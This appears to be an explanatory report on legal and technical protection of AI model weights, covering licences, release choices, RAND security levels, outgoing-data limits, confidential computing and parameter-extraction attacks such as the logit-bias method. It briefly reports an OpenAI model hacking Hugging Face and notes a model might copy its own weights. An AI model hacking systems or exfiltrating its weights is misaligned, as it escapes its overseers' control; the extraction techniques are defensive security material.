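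American appeals courts disagree about how far this argument goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a set of telephone listings on compact disc and put them online for profit, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. Copyright probably didn't protect the listings themselves, for the same reason it didn't protect the directory in *Feist*. The court enforced the licence anyway, because a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the people who accept it.

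A different appeals court took a stricter view in 2022. The website Genius published song lyrics that its users had transcribed. It did not own the copyright in the songs, but its terms prohibited commercial copying. Genius suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, so it marked some lyrics with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and the pattern appeared on Google. The court still rejected the contract claim, because the promise Genius wanted to enforce was essentially a promise not to copy.

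State-law claims can also fail if they would interfere with the purposes of federal copyright law, even when the rights they assert are not equivalent to those under copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California used this reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts. The judge objected to X controlling who could copy posts that belonged to its users.

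Copyright law is more likely to preempt some contract terms than others. Henderson and Lemley think courts are even less likely to enforce bans on building competing models than rules against harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation. A blanket ban on copying or redistributing weights closely resembles copyright. A customer's promise to pay for access and an employee's promise to keep the weights confidential are safer, because breaking them involves more than copying. Preemption does not affect a DTSA claim, since the DTSA is a federal law.

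Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They suspected that developers doubted they would win. OpenEvidence's contract claim survived an early challenge in January 2026, but the case settled before a final ruling. Henderson and Lemley would be content for courts to reject many of these terms, because they can discourage good-faith research and restrict competition. They acknowledge that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. They would prefer that legislators, rather than private companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid.

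## Choosing what to release and in what form

Trade secret law may protect weights that stay on a developer's own machines, but not weights the developer has published. Where a developer lets the file go therefore determines how much legal protection it keeps. The table lists six options, starting with the one that leaves the developer the most control. A developer can choose a different option for each of its models.

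| Option | Who could copy the weights | What stays secret | Main legal claims left | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff with access, intruders | Everything, perhaps even the model's existence | Trade secret, employment contracts | Yes |
| Hosted access | Staff with access, intruders | Weights, code and data, but not how the model behaves | Trade secret, terms of use | Yes, but customers keep their answers |
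| Weights with a cloud partner or on a government network | The host's staff as well | The same, if the host keeps its promises | Trade secret, contract with the host | Only with the host's help |
| Weights inside a phone or other device | Any buyer with the right tools | Code and data, and the weights until somebody extracts them | Licence, and trade secret against thieves but probably not against buyers who reverse engineer | Only for future copies |
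| Open weights under a restrictive licence | Anyone | Training code and data | Licence, mainly against people who accepted it | No |
| Full release with code and data | Anyone | Staff know-how, unpublished experiments | Copyright in the code, through its licence | No |

### Keeping the weights in-house

A developer can profit from a model without selling it, for example by using it to do research or write software. Constantin (2026) reported in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief the Trump administration in late July 2026 on one such model. It had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and hacked Hugging Face, the site where many developers share their models. A model can therefore affect outsiders even when its developer keeps the weights in-house.

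Most developers need customers, and hosted access lets them serve customers without handing over the weights. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol through its ChatGPT and Codex products and its API. According to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, the company cut Astra's standard API prices by 20% compared with the previous version and added a faster mode that uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. A developer can make such changes at any time because every request passes through its system. It can also add a safeguard for all users at once, suspend an abusive customer or retire the model, though it cannot take back answers that customers have already saved.

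### Weights on somebody else's computers

Hosted models often run on a partner's machines. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI described Microsoft as its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. A partner's administrators may be able to copy the weights unless protected hardware stops them. But the partner has promised confidentiality, and if the weights leak through its fault, the developer can sue it, and it can afford to pay damages.

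Some customers cannot send their data to an outside company, so the weights have to go to them. The best-documented case is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which works on American nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI's representatives arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model.

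In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, which by then was on a classified network. Researchers from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages.

The weights are probably at least as safe from thieves at the laboratory as in a commercial data centre, because the laboratory already guards nuclear secrets and its computers have no connection to the internet. But this isolation presumably also prevents OpenAI from watching requests as they arrive or switching the model off remotely. Instead, OpenAI said it would review proposed uses carefully, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. If it wanted the weights back, it would have to rely on the laboratory to delete every copy.

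### Models inside phones and apps

An app that works without a network connection has to contain the weights. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Running the model on the phone also keeps the user's data private and avoids the delay of contacting a server.

Of the six options, this is the most like selling a compiled program, because the buyer has a copy to take apart. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how well app makers protected their models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Their software unpacked each app, looked for model files and checked whether the bytes looked almost perfectly random, as encrypted data does. In 602 of the 1,468 apps with models (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone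 could copy them by unpacking the app.

The team then tried to recover the encrypted models. A phone has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so the researchers ran the apps on their own device and inspected its memory with a common testing tool. They usually copied the model just before the app discarded it. They reported extracting models from 66% of the protected apps. This presumably means 66% of the apps they attacked, because the 18 different models they obtained appeared in 347 apps, which they give as 43% of all protected apps. Many app makers had bought their models from the same few suppliers, so one extraction could affect dozens of products.

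These figures are more than six years old, but researchers still rely on them. *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats them and adds that a later tool, DeMistify, successfully ran 82.73% of the models it extracted from apps.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied Apple's own software instead of other companies' apps. They examined 1,137 model files and bundles, most of them from recent versions of Apple's operating systems. In 368 of these, about a third, they found readable weights with no encryption that their software recognised. The count includes a model more than once if Apple ships it on several devices. It may also be somewhat too high, because 43 of the 281 raw weight files passed the test for readable weights only on samples in which every number was the same.

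The team reported a crash and two leaks of internal information to Apple, which declined all three because they did not cross a security boundary. The team did not report the readable weights. Apple may not mind if people read many of these weights, since the models do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging, and a competitor would gain little by stealing them.

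Encryption can still slow a thief down. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, that an attacker can have the file without having a usable model. Some developers use their own encryption and unusual file formats, which an attacker has to work out first. Like compiling, this protects the owner only while recovery takes more work than most people will do.

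Buyers may generally reverse engineer a product, so if a buyer extracts a model's weights, the developer would have to rely on a licence that forbids reverse engineering, or on unfair competition law, as Douyin did in China. To help prove copying, *THEMIS* (2025) proposes watermarking models on devices with a hidden pattern that the owner can later detect. A watermark can show where a model came from, but it doesn't give the owner a right to stop others from using the model.

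### Publishing the weights

Several firms publish some models and keep others closed. OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025), but continued to offer its leading models only as a hosted service. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. The Gemma 4 family, released in 2026, includes two versions small enough for phones. An app maker that uses one of these versions has no secret weights to protect unless it has fine-tuned the model.

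OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that allows nearly any use. Other developers write their own licences, and Cooley describes their common restrictions. Some forbid particular uses or limit commercial use. Some limit the volume of use. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Others require a product to display the model's name. A licence may also forbid using the model or its answers to train a competing one, or require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms.

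A licence can allow a company to use a model internally but impose extra duties if the company builds it into a product for customers. Cooley therefore advises companies to consider, before deploying a model, how their use of it might change. A licence mainly influences businesses that want to stay on good terms with the developer or avoid a lawsuit, since it may not bind people who never accepted it.

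A full release includes the model's data and training code along with the weights. A Swiss public consortium published all of these for its model, so other people can check its work and try to repeat the training. A public body can justify this more easily than a company because it does not have to recover the cost from customers. Even then, its staff know things they never wrote down, such as which experiments failed.

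Neither kind of release can be undone. A developer can delete its download page and publish the next model on stricter terms, but people who have the old files can keep using and copying them. A developer that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights later.

### The case for withholding and the case for release

Money is the most obvious reason to withhold weights. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. Other companies can host a published model and undercut its developer.

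This matters less to a firm that makes its money from something else. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia has released models that companies can run on their own servers, and that the accounting firm EY is adapting them for financial documents. Nvidia sells chips for such servers, so it can profit from a model it gives away. A developer that sells only access to its models has no such income.

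Withholding weights also has less benefit when a rival publishes a similar model. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly using open Chinese models because the models were cheaper than American ones and about as good. A developer in that market may lose customers whether or not it publishes its own weights.

The safety argument for withholding weights is that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes them. It can't see or stop what people do with the model, and others can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. American national security officials were alarmed when the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes their alarm to the combination of strong coding ability, low cost, freely available weights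 and a lack of guardrails.

Supporters of open weights can reply that closed models also cause harm, as the hacking of Hugging Face showed, and that one firm's caution achieves little if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. This reply is good when a model is no more capable than those already available, but much weaker when it would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. A developer can reduce this risk by hosting a new model for some months and watching how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish its weights.

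Governments could take the decision away from developers. Lawfare wrote that after the Kimi release, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. OpenAI, which keeps its own best models closed, signed it days later, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation. By September, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against one.

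European law gives developers a modest incentive to publish their weights. The AI Act excuses providers of open source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. A developer whose licence restricts how people use the weights may not qualify for the exemption.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers test the model without asking permission and be sure that nobody has altered it between tests. A developer could instead keep the weights secret and give selected researchers supervised access, but it would then be choosing its own critics and could refuse the ones it expected to be harshest.

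Release also helps competition. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. With open weights, they can adapt a model to their own language and laws.

However, a firm that publishes its weights may be helping its future rivals. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese developers initially built on Meta's Llama. Mozilla found that by August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Llama was one of many influences on these developers, but it gave some of them an early start. The public may benefit from that competition even if Meta does not.

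Open weights make customers less dependent on the developer. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, and the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw the model. But they also take on work that a hosting company would otherwise do, such as securing the system, monitoring its use and fixing faults. Cooley adds that the developer may not promise to cover legal claims over the model's answers. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames this on poor tools, not the models' abilities. Customers can avoid much of the work of running an open model by paying another company to host it, and they can still switch hosts later.

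### A firm with two models

Suppose a firm has just trained two models. The large one cost $300 million and is among the best available. The small one cost $3 million, runs on a phone, and is about as good as several models that anyone can download. The firm expects both to be out of date in ten months. The training money is already spent, so the firm should compare only what it could still gain or lose.

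Hosting the large model would bring in $15 million a month after running costs, or $150 million over the ten months. If the firm published the weights, cheaper hosts would probably take about half of that business, a loss of $75 million. The small model would earn only $100,000 a month because customers have free alternatives. Publishing it would cost the firm at most $1 million.

The firm hopes that developers who try the small model will later pay for the large one. It expects to gain 1,000 new customers this way, each worth $2,000 in profit, for a total of $2 million. Publishing the small model would pay for itself even if only half of them came. Publishing the large model would have to attract 37,500 such customers to recover $75 million, and the firm would have no better model left to sell them.

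These estimates could easily be wrong. If the firm hosts the large model and regrets it, it can still publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. This is another reason to host the model first and consider publishing its weights once better models have replaced it.

Before publishing the small model, the firm should fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals, since outsiders will be able to do the same, and test whether that copy gives more help with dangerous tasks than models people can already download. If it does, the firm should offer the model only as a hosted service and accept the loss of customers. Otherwise, it can publish the weights with software to run them. The firm should keep the training code secret because it used the same code to train the large model.

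The firm then needs a licence for the small model. A standard open source licence suits its purpose better than one that forbids people to train competing models, because that ban would be hard to enforce and might put off the businesses the firm wants to attract.

Now suppose a defence ministry asks to run the large model on its own isolated network. The firm could agree to an installation like the one at Los Alamos, with limits on who may use the model and a requirement to delete every copy when the contract ends. If the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the weights will leak from the ministry, and a leak would cost it the same $75 million as publishing them, the expected loss is $750,000. The contract is worth signing only if it earns more than that after all other costs.

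## Keeping the weight files from being copied

A developer that hosts its best model keeps the weights away from customers, but still has to protect them from employees, contractors, cloud staff and intruders. Precautions such as encryption, strong passwords and access logs work for weights and source code alike. The two differ mainly in where the files have to be, who needs to read them and how large they are.

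### More machines, fewer readers

A firm that hosts ordinary software can run the compiled program on its servers and leave the source code with its programmers. A model has no second form that could run in place of its weights, so the developer has to load the weights a rival wants onto every machine that answers requests. *CloakLM* contrasts this with training, when the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed computer clusters.

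Weights are easier to protect from staff than source code is. Programmers have to read source code to do their jobs, and many keep a copy on their own computers. Hardly anyone needs to read weights. Researchers want to run a model, test it or train it further, and software can do that for them without giving them the file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, argues for concentrating on weights instead of the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together), partly because many more employees need to know the architecture. An engineer can also memorise an architecture, but not a trillion numbers.

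Research methods are as hard to contain as the architecture. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that some of the most valuable ideas in AI have no "size defense" and could leak through an overheard phone call.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies. The study listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the specialists judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each of its security levels describes the protection a developer needs against one of those classes and includes the measures from the levels below it.

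| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage, restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people |
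| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely disconnected network, supervision of everyone who enters |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the file: two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

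These levels rest on expert judgment, not on trials against real thieves. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed so much about the top levels that some thought the level 3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined superpower. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that a developer can pass or fail.

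These security levels are still the usual yardstick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept them for weights and added a parallel set for research know-how, based on a workshop and interviews with twenty experts. They suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Some developers have their own standards. The one Anthropic adopted in May 2025 covers theft by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by insiders with unusually extensive access or states that specifically target the company.

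In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the levels leading developers meet aren't public, but guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below, citing two people familiar with security assessments, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which adds that the news agency Reuters could not verify the report.

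In the responses described in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company mentioned a security level. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. If the assessments are right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a capable state that makes their weights a priority.

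### Fewer people and fewer copies

Least privilege, the oldest of these defences, means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. Suppose 1,000 employees can each copy a weight file on their own, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If only 20 people have that access, the chance falls to about 2%.

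A rule that two people must approve any copying reduces the risk further. At least two of the 20 would have to be dishonest and find each other. The probability that at least two are dishonest is about one in 5,000. The real risk is higher, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit two people deliberately and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

Some of RAND's specialists insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Better tools can ease the conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting how many people can access weights unilaterally by building interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work, and then strengthening those interfaces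 against attack. For example, a researcher could start a fine-tuning run and see the results without being able to download the model.

Least privilege tends to weaken over time. Employees change teams and keep their old permissions, or an engineer gets emergency access during a breakdown and nobody withdraws it. An intruder who takes over an employee's account gets all of that employee's permissions. A developer that counts only its own staff can underestimate how many people it has to trust, since a cloud partner's technicians may also be able to reach the machines.

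Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps because a thief needs only one. RAND identifies five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public hosting and installation at another organisation. Each can produce extra copies, such as a backup or a version a researcher saved for an experiment. A forgotten backup can expose the weights even if the developer guards its main servers perfectly, so the developer needs a register of every copy and an alarm when a new one appears. It cannot reduce the number very far, though, because a service with copies in only one data centre would stop whenever that centre lost power.

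The software that runs the model has to read the weights, so any flaw in it could expose them. RAND's level 3 calls for keeping this software small, giving it only simple ways to use the weights and relying on as little outside code as possible. Carlini's 3,000-byte program for GPT-2 shows how little code the calculation itself needs. Commercial serving software is much larger because it divides the work among many chips and handles many customers at once. A developer can still move accounts, billing and the chat page to other machines, so that a mistake in one of them doesn't directly expose the weights.

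Hardened software can also fail through routine maintenance. Engineers add features, update third-party components, and want access to the software's internals when something breaks. Each change may reopen a route that an earlier review closed, so the developer has to keep testing the software as long as it is in use.

### Limiting outgoing data

Because a weight file is so large, the developer can slow down copying by limiting the speed of the connection out of its data centre. This defence hardly works for source code, which takes up much less space. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The file takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, sending it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

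A thief could compress the file first. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for example in four bits instead of sixteen. The lost precision usually makes the model slightly worse, but it remains useful. The file shrinks to a quarter of its size, so copying it out takes about a quarter of the time.

| Limit on outgoing data | Two bytes per weight (2 terabytes) | Four bits per weight (0.5 terabytes) |
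|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

The firm with the $300 million model expected it to be out of date in ten months. If the model had a trillion weights and the theft began on the first day, a thief limited to 1 megabit a second would finish copying the full file with about four months of the model's useful life left. Copying the four-bit version instead would leave more than eight months. A developer that calculates its safety margin from the original file may greatly overestimate it.

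Such a limit does almost nothing to protect source code. At about 30 bytes a line, the 523,000 lines of the rebuilt *Resident Evil 4* would total 16 megabytes, which takes about two minutes to send at 1 megabit a second. The courier's 75-byte weight file would take less than a thousandth of a second to send at that rate.

RAND's specialists argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others said they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. A rough calculation suggests that much depends on where the developer applies the limit, and that a single limit for the whole service would be nearly useless. If a typical answer is 2,000 bytes long and the service sends 100,000 answers a second, the limit would have to allow 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief who could use that whole connection would have the 2-terabyte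 file in under three hours.

Now suppose the developer divides its machines into 1,000 groups, each with its own copy of the model and an outgoing limit of 2 megabits a second. Each group needs 1.6 megabits a second to serve its customers, leaving 0.4 spare. A thief who used only one group's spare capacity would need 463 days to copy the full file, or 116 days for the four-bit version. Taking more would delay customers' answers, which the developer's staff should notice. A thief with access to many groups could still take a different part of the file from each, so the developer also has to look for unusual traffic across all of them. A service that produces video would need far more outgoing capacity, which would make the limit much less effective.

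A limit on outgoing data gives somebody more time to discover a theft, but this helps only if somebody is watching. The limit also covers only the connection the developer applies it to. A thief could still carry the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket, so RAND's level 4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights. That level also calls for hardware to enforce the data limit, because an intruder who controls a server can change a limit set in its software. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

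### Protecting weights in memory

Encryption protects a stored file well, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use, even from the cloud company that owns the machine. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine produces a report of the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's key server releases the decryption key only if the report matches software the developer has approved. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the cloud company's software cannot read.

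Confidential computing was one of the few measures that RAND's specialists overwhelmingly favoured, although in 2024 they did not consider it ready for commercial use. Nvidia's more recent chips support it, but *CloakLM* reports that most models still run without it. One reason is that it adds roughly 10 to 20% to response times.

Confidential computing also has gaps. On current Nvidia chips, the weights are unencrypted in the graphics processor's own memory. Access rules protect them there, but someone with physical control of the hardware might get around them. The largest protected system that *CloakLM* describes is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, so a model spread over several racks sends data across connections outside the protected system. A single machine that doesn't support the technology breaks the protection for the whole group. Confidential computing also doesn't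 help if the approved software has a flaw that reveals the weights, because the key server will still release the key to that software.

*CloakLM* offers a lower-overhead defence for weights in memory. Serving software normally stores a model in long unbroken stretches, roughly in the order the model uses it, so someone who obtained the raw memory contents could use that order to reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the 2-megabyte blocks that contain them, and periodically moves the blocks again. The machine keeps an index of where everything is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the link between the graphics processor and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic, to slow down anyone copying data out over that link.

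CloakLM's designers, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the smallest, Llama 3.1, it reduced the share of the model stored in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2%. They then tried to reassemble models from captured memory, assuming that the thief knew the architecture and had one correct answer to check against. In about eight hours, they could reassemble models of up to 11 gigabytes without CloakLM, but not even a 64-megabyte model with it.

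The designers found no measurable change in the time each processing step took, but each reshuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds. They suggest reshuffling once every 1,000 steps, which adds an average of 1.6 to 3 milliseconds per step. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, that would slow it by 5 to 10%, so an operator who wants almost no slowdown would have to reshuffle less often.

One way of reassembling the blocks failed in the test, but a cleverer method might succeed. CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and the serving software are trustworthy. An intruder who controls them can read the index, and so can a dishonest administrator. The designers say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. Compiling likewise makes source code harder to recover, but not impossible.

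### Insiders, contractors and states

Few thefts of secret weights are public knowledge. RAND counted one case by 2024, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and a recipient passed the weights on. The leaked Mistral file was a quantised (compressed) version, so compression is a practical concern.

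The incidents that became public in 2026 involved other things that developers guard. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed confidential technical and commercial plans. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that police arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No plea has been reported, and prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government was involved. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

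If the charge is true, the case illustrates why research know-how is harder to protect than weights. A microphone could record someone explaining how to train the next model, but not a weight file. Linwei Ding also stole know-how from Google, taking more than 2,000 pages, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). That many pages might fill a few dozen megabytes, small enough to look like ordinary office traffic.

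In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling firms had used a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access had been possible for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights, and the damage was limited because the key let people use the model without being able to copy it.

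These cases are weak evidence of what states can do, because a successful state operation may never become public. RAND notes that sophisticated intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone finds them, and several national security experts told it that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had stayed secret. RAND also warns against judging a system's safety by the price of an attack. A method that would cost a criminal gang $500,000 to develop may cost an intelligence agency very little if the agency already has it for other purposes.

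To defend against such an opponent, a developer has to give up a good deal of convenience. ProtoThema notes that stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could slow development while companies are racing each other. A developer that tightens security alone may fall behind a less careful rival, which is one argument for government help or common rules. A capable model might also try to copy its own weights, and restrictions on access and outgoing data help guard against that too.

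### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer with modest defences could comply by describing them accurately and keeping to them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

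SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied a developer's best model and no one was hurt as a result, the developer might therefore have no duty under this part of the law to report the theft.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over allegedly unsafe testing, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. The suit does not concern stolen weights.

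The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Signatories must state which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that are not states. The recommended measures include a register of the devices and locations that store weights, encryption, and interfaces that limit how fast data can leave. Developers may use other measures if they achieve the same goals.

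The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident even if no one is hurt, and gives developers five days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Stealing such a model would add little to the danger to the public, though it could still cost the developer money.

Disclosing security practices in general terms gives thieves little help. A capable attacker already assumes that a leading developer encrypts its files and restricts access, and good encryption remains secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is secret. But specific details would be useful to a thief, such as the location of a backup, the traffic level that sets off an alarm or the names of the people who can approve a copy. RAND's level 4 includes keeping such details secret.

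SB 53 lets developers remove information from the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The EU Code calls only for public summaries, and lets developers leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their defences.

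These exceptions make it harder for outsiders to tell a well-protected developer from one that only describes its security well. Independent evaluators could inspect the defences confidentially and publish an overall result. They would not need a copy of the weights, since they could examine access records and try to get test files out. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving evaluators access to companies' internal systems, according to ProtoThema. Even an overall result could show a hostile state that a developer was vulnerable. But a state able to exploit the weakness could probably find it anyway, while customers, investors and regulators have no such means of finding out.

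A written framework can also help a developer show in a trade secret case that it took reasonable measures. But if the developer ignored its own framework, a defendant could use the document against it.

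## Limiting what a model's answers give away

Even if a developer guards its weight files perfectly, competitors can study the millions of answers its model gives. Someone might use the answers to calculate some of the model's weights, which is known as parameter extraction. They might also train their own model on the answers, which is known as distillation and copies abilities but not weights. Developers have found fairly simple ways to hinder parameter extraction. Distillation is harder to prevent because an answer good enough for a customer is usually good enough to train on.

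### Calculating weights from answers

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that users of commercial prediction services could work out a model's weights from its answers. Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and request predictions over the internet. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, such as a 93% chance that a borrower will repay a loan. In a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, each confidence value gives one equation for the unknown weights. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns (100 weights and a constant), so 101 random requests are normally enough to solve for all of them.

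The researchers copied a model for recognising digits on Amazon's service with 650 requests in 70 seconds. On BigML they copied decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about the input, with up to 4,013 requests. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, as stand-ins for other people's. Without the confidence values, copying still worked but took up to 100 times as many requests.

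Nobody has copied a large language model this way, because it has far more weights, arranged in many layers. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Just before choosing each token, it produces a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The attack depends on the vocabulary being much larger than the width.

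Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. One prompt produces the scores 1, 0, 2 and 3, and another produces 0, 1, 1 and −1. A third produces 2, 3, 7 and 3, which is twice the first list plus three times the second. If every further prompt also gives a mixture of the first two lists, the attacker knows that the width is two. The two lists also describe the last layer, but other pairs of mixtures would describe it equally well, and the attacker can't tell which pair the model uses.

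OpenAI's service showed customers only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the scores of all tokens. But it let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Suppose "zebra" is too unlikely to make the top five. The attacker adds 10 to its score, and the reported probabilities now imply that its score is 2 points higher than that of "the". Its original score must therefore have been 8 points lower than that of "the". By repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, the attacker can work out every score, except for a constant added to all of them that doesn't affect the probabilities.

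With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the last layer of two models, ada (width 1,024) for $4 and babbage (width 2,048) for $12. They measured only the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it, to protect the weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

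A rival could do little with the last layer alone. In the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, which had 65 billion weights, the last layer turns a list of 8,192 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, so it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the weights of the earlier layers, because those layers do more than mix their inputs in fixed proportions.

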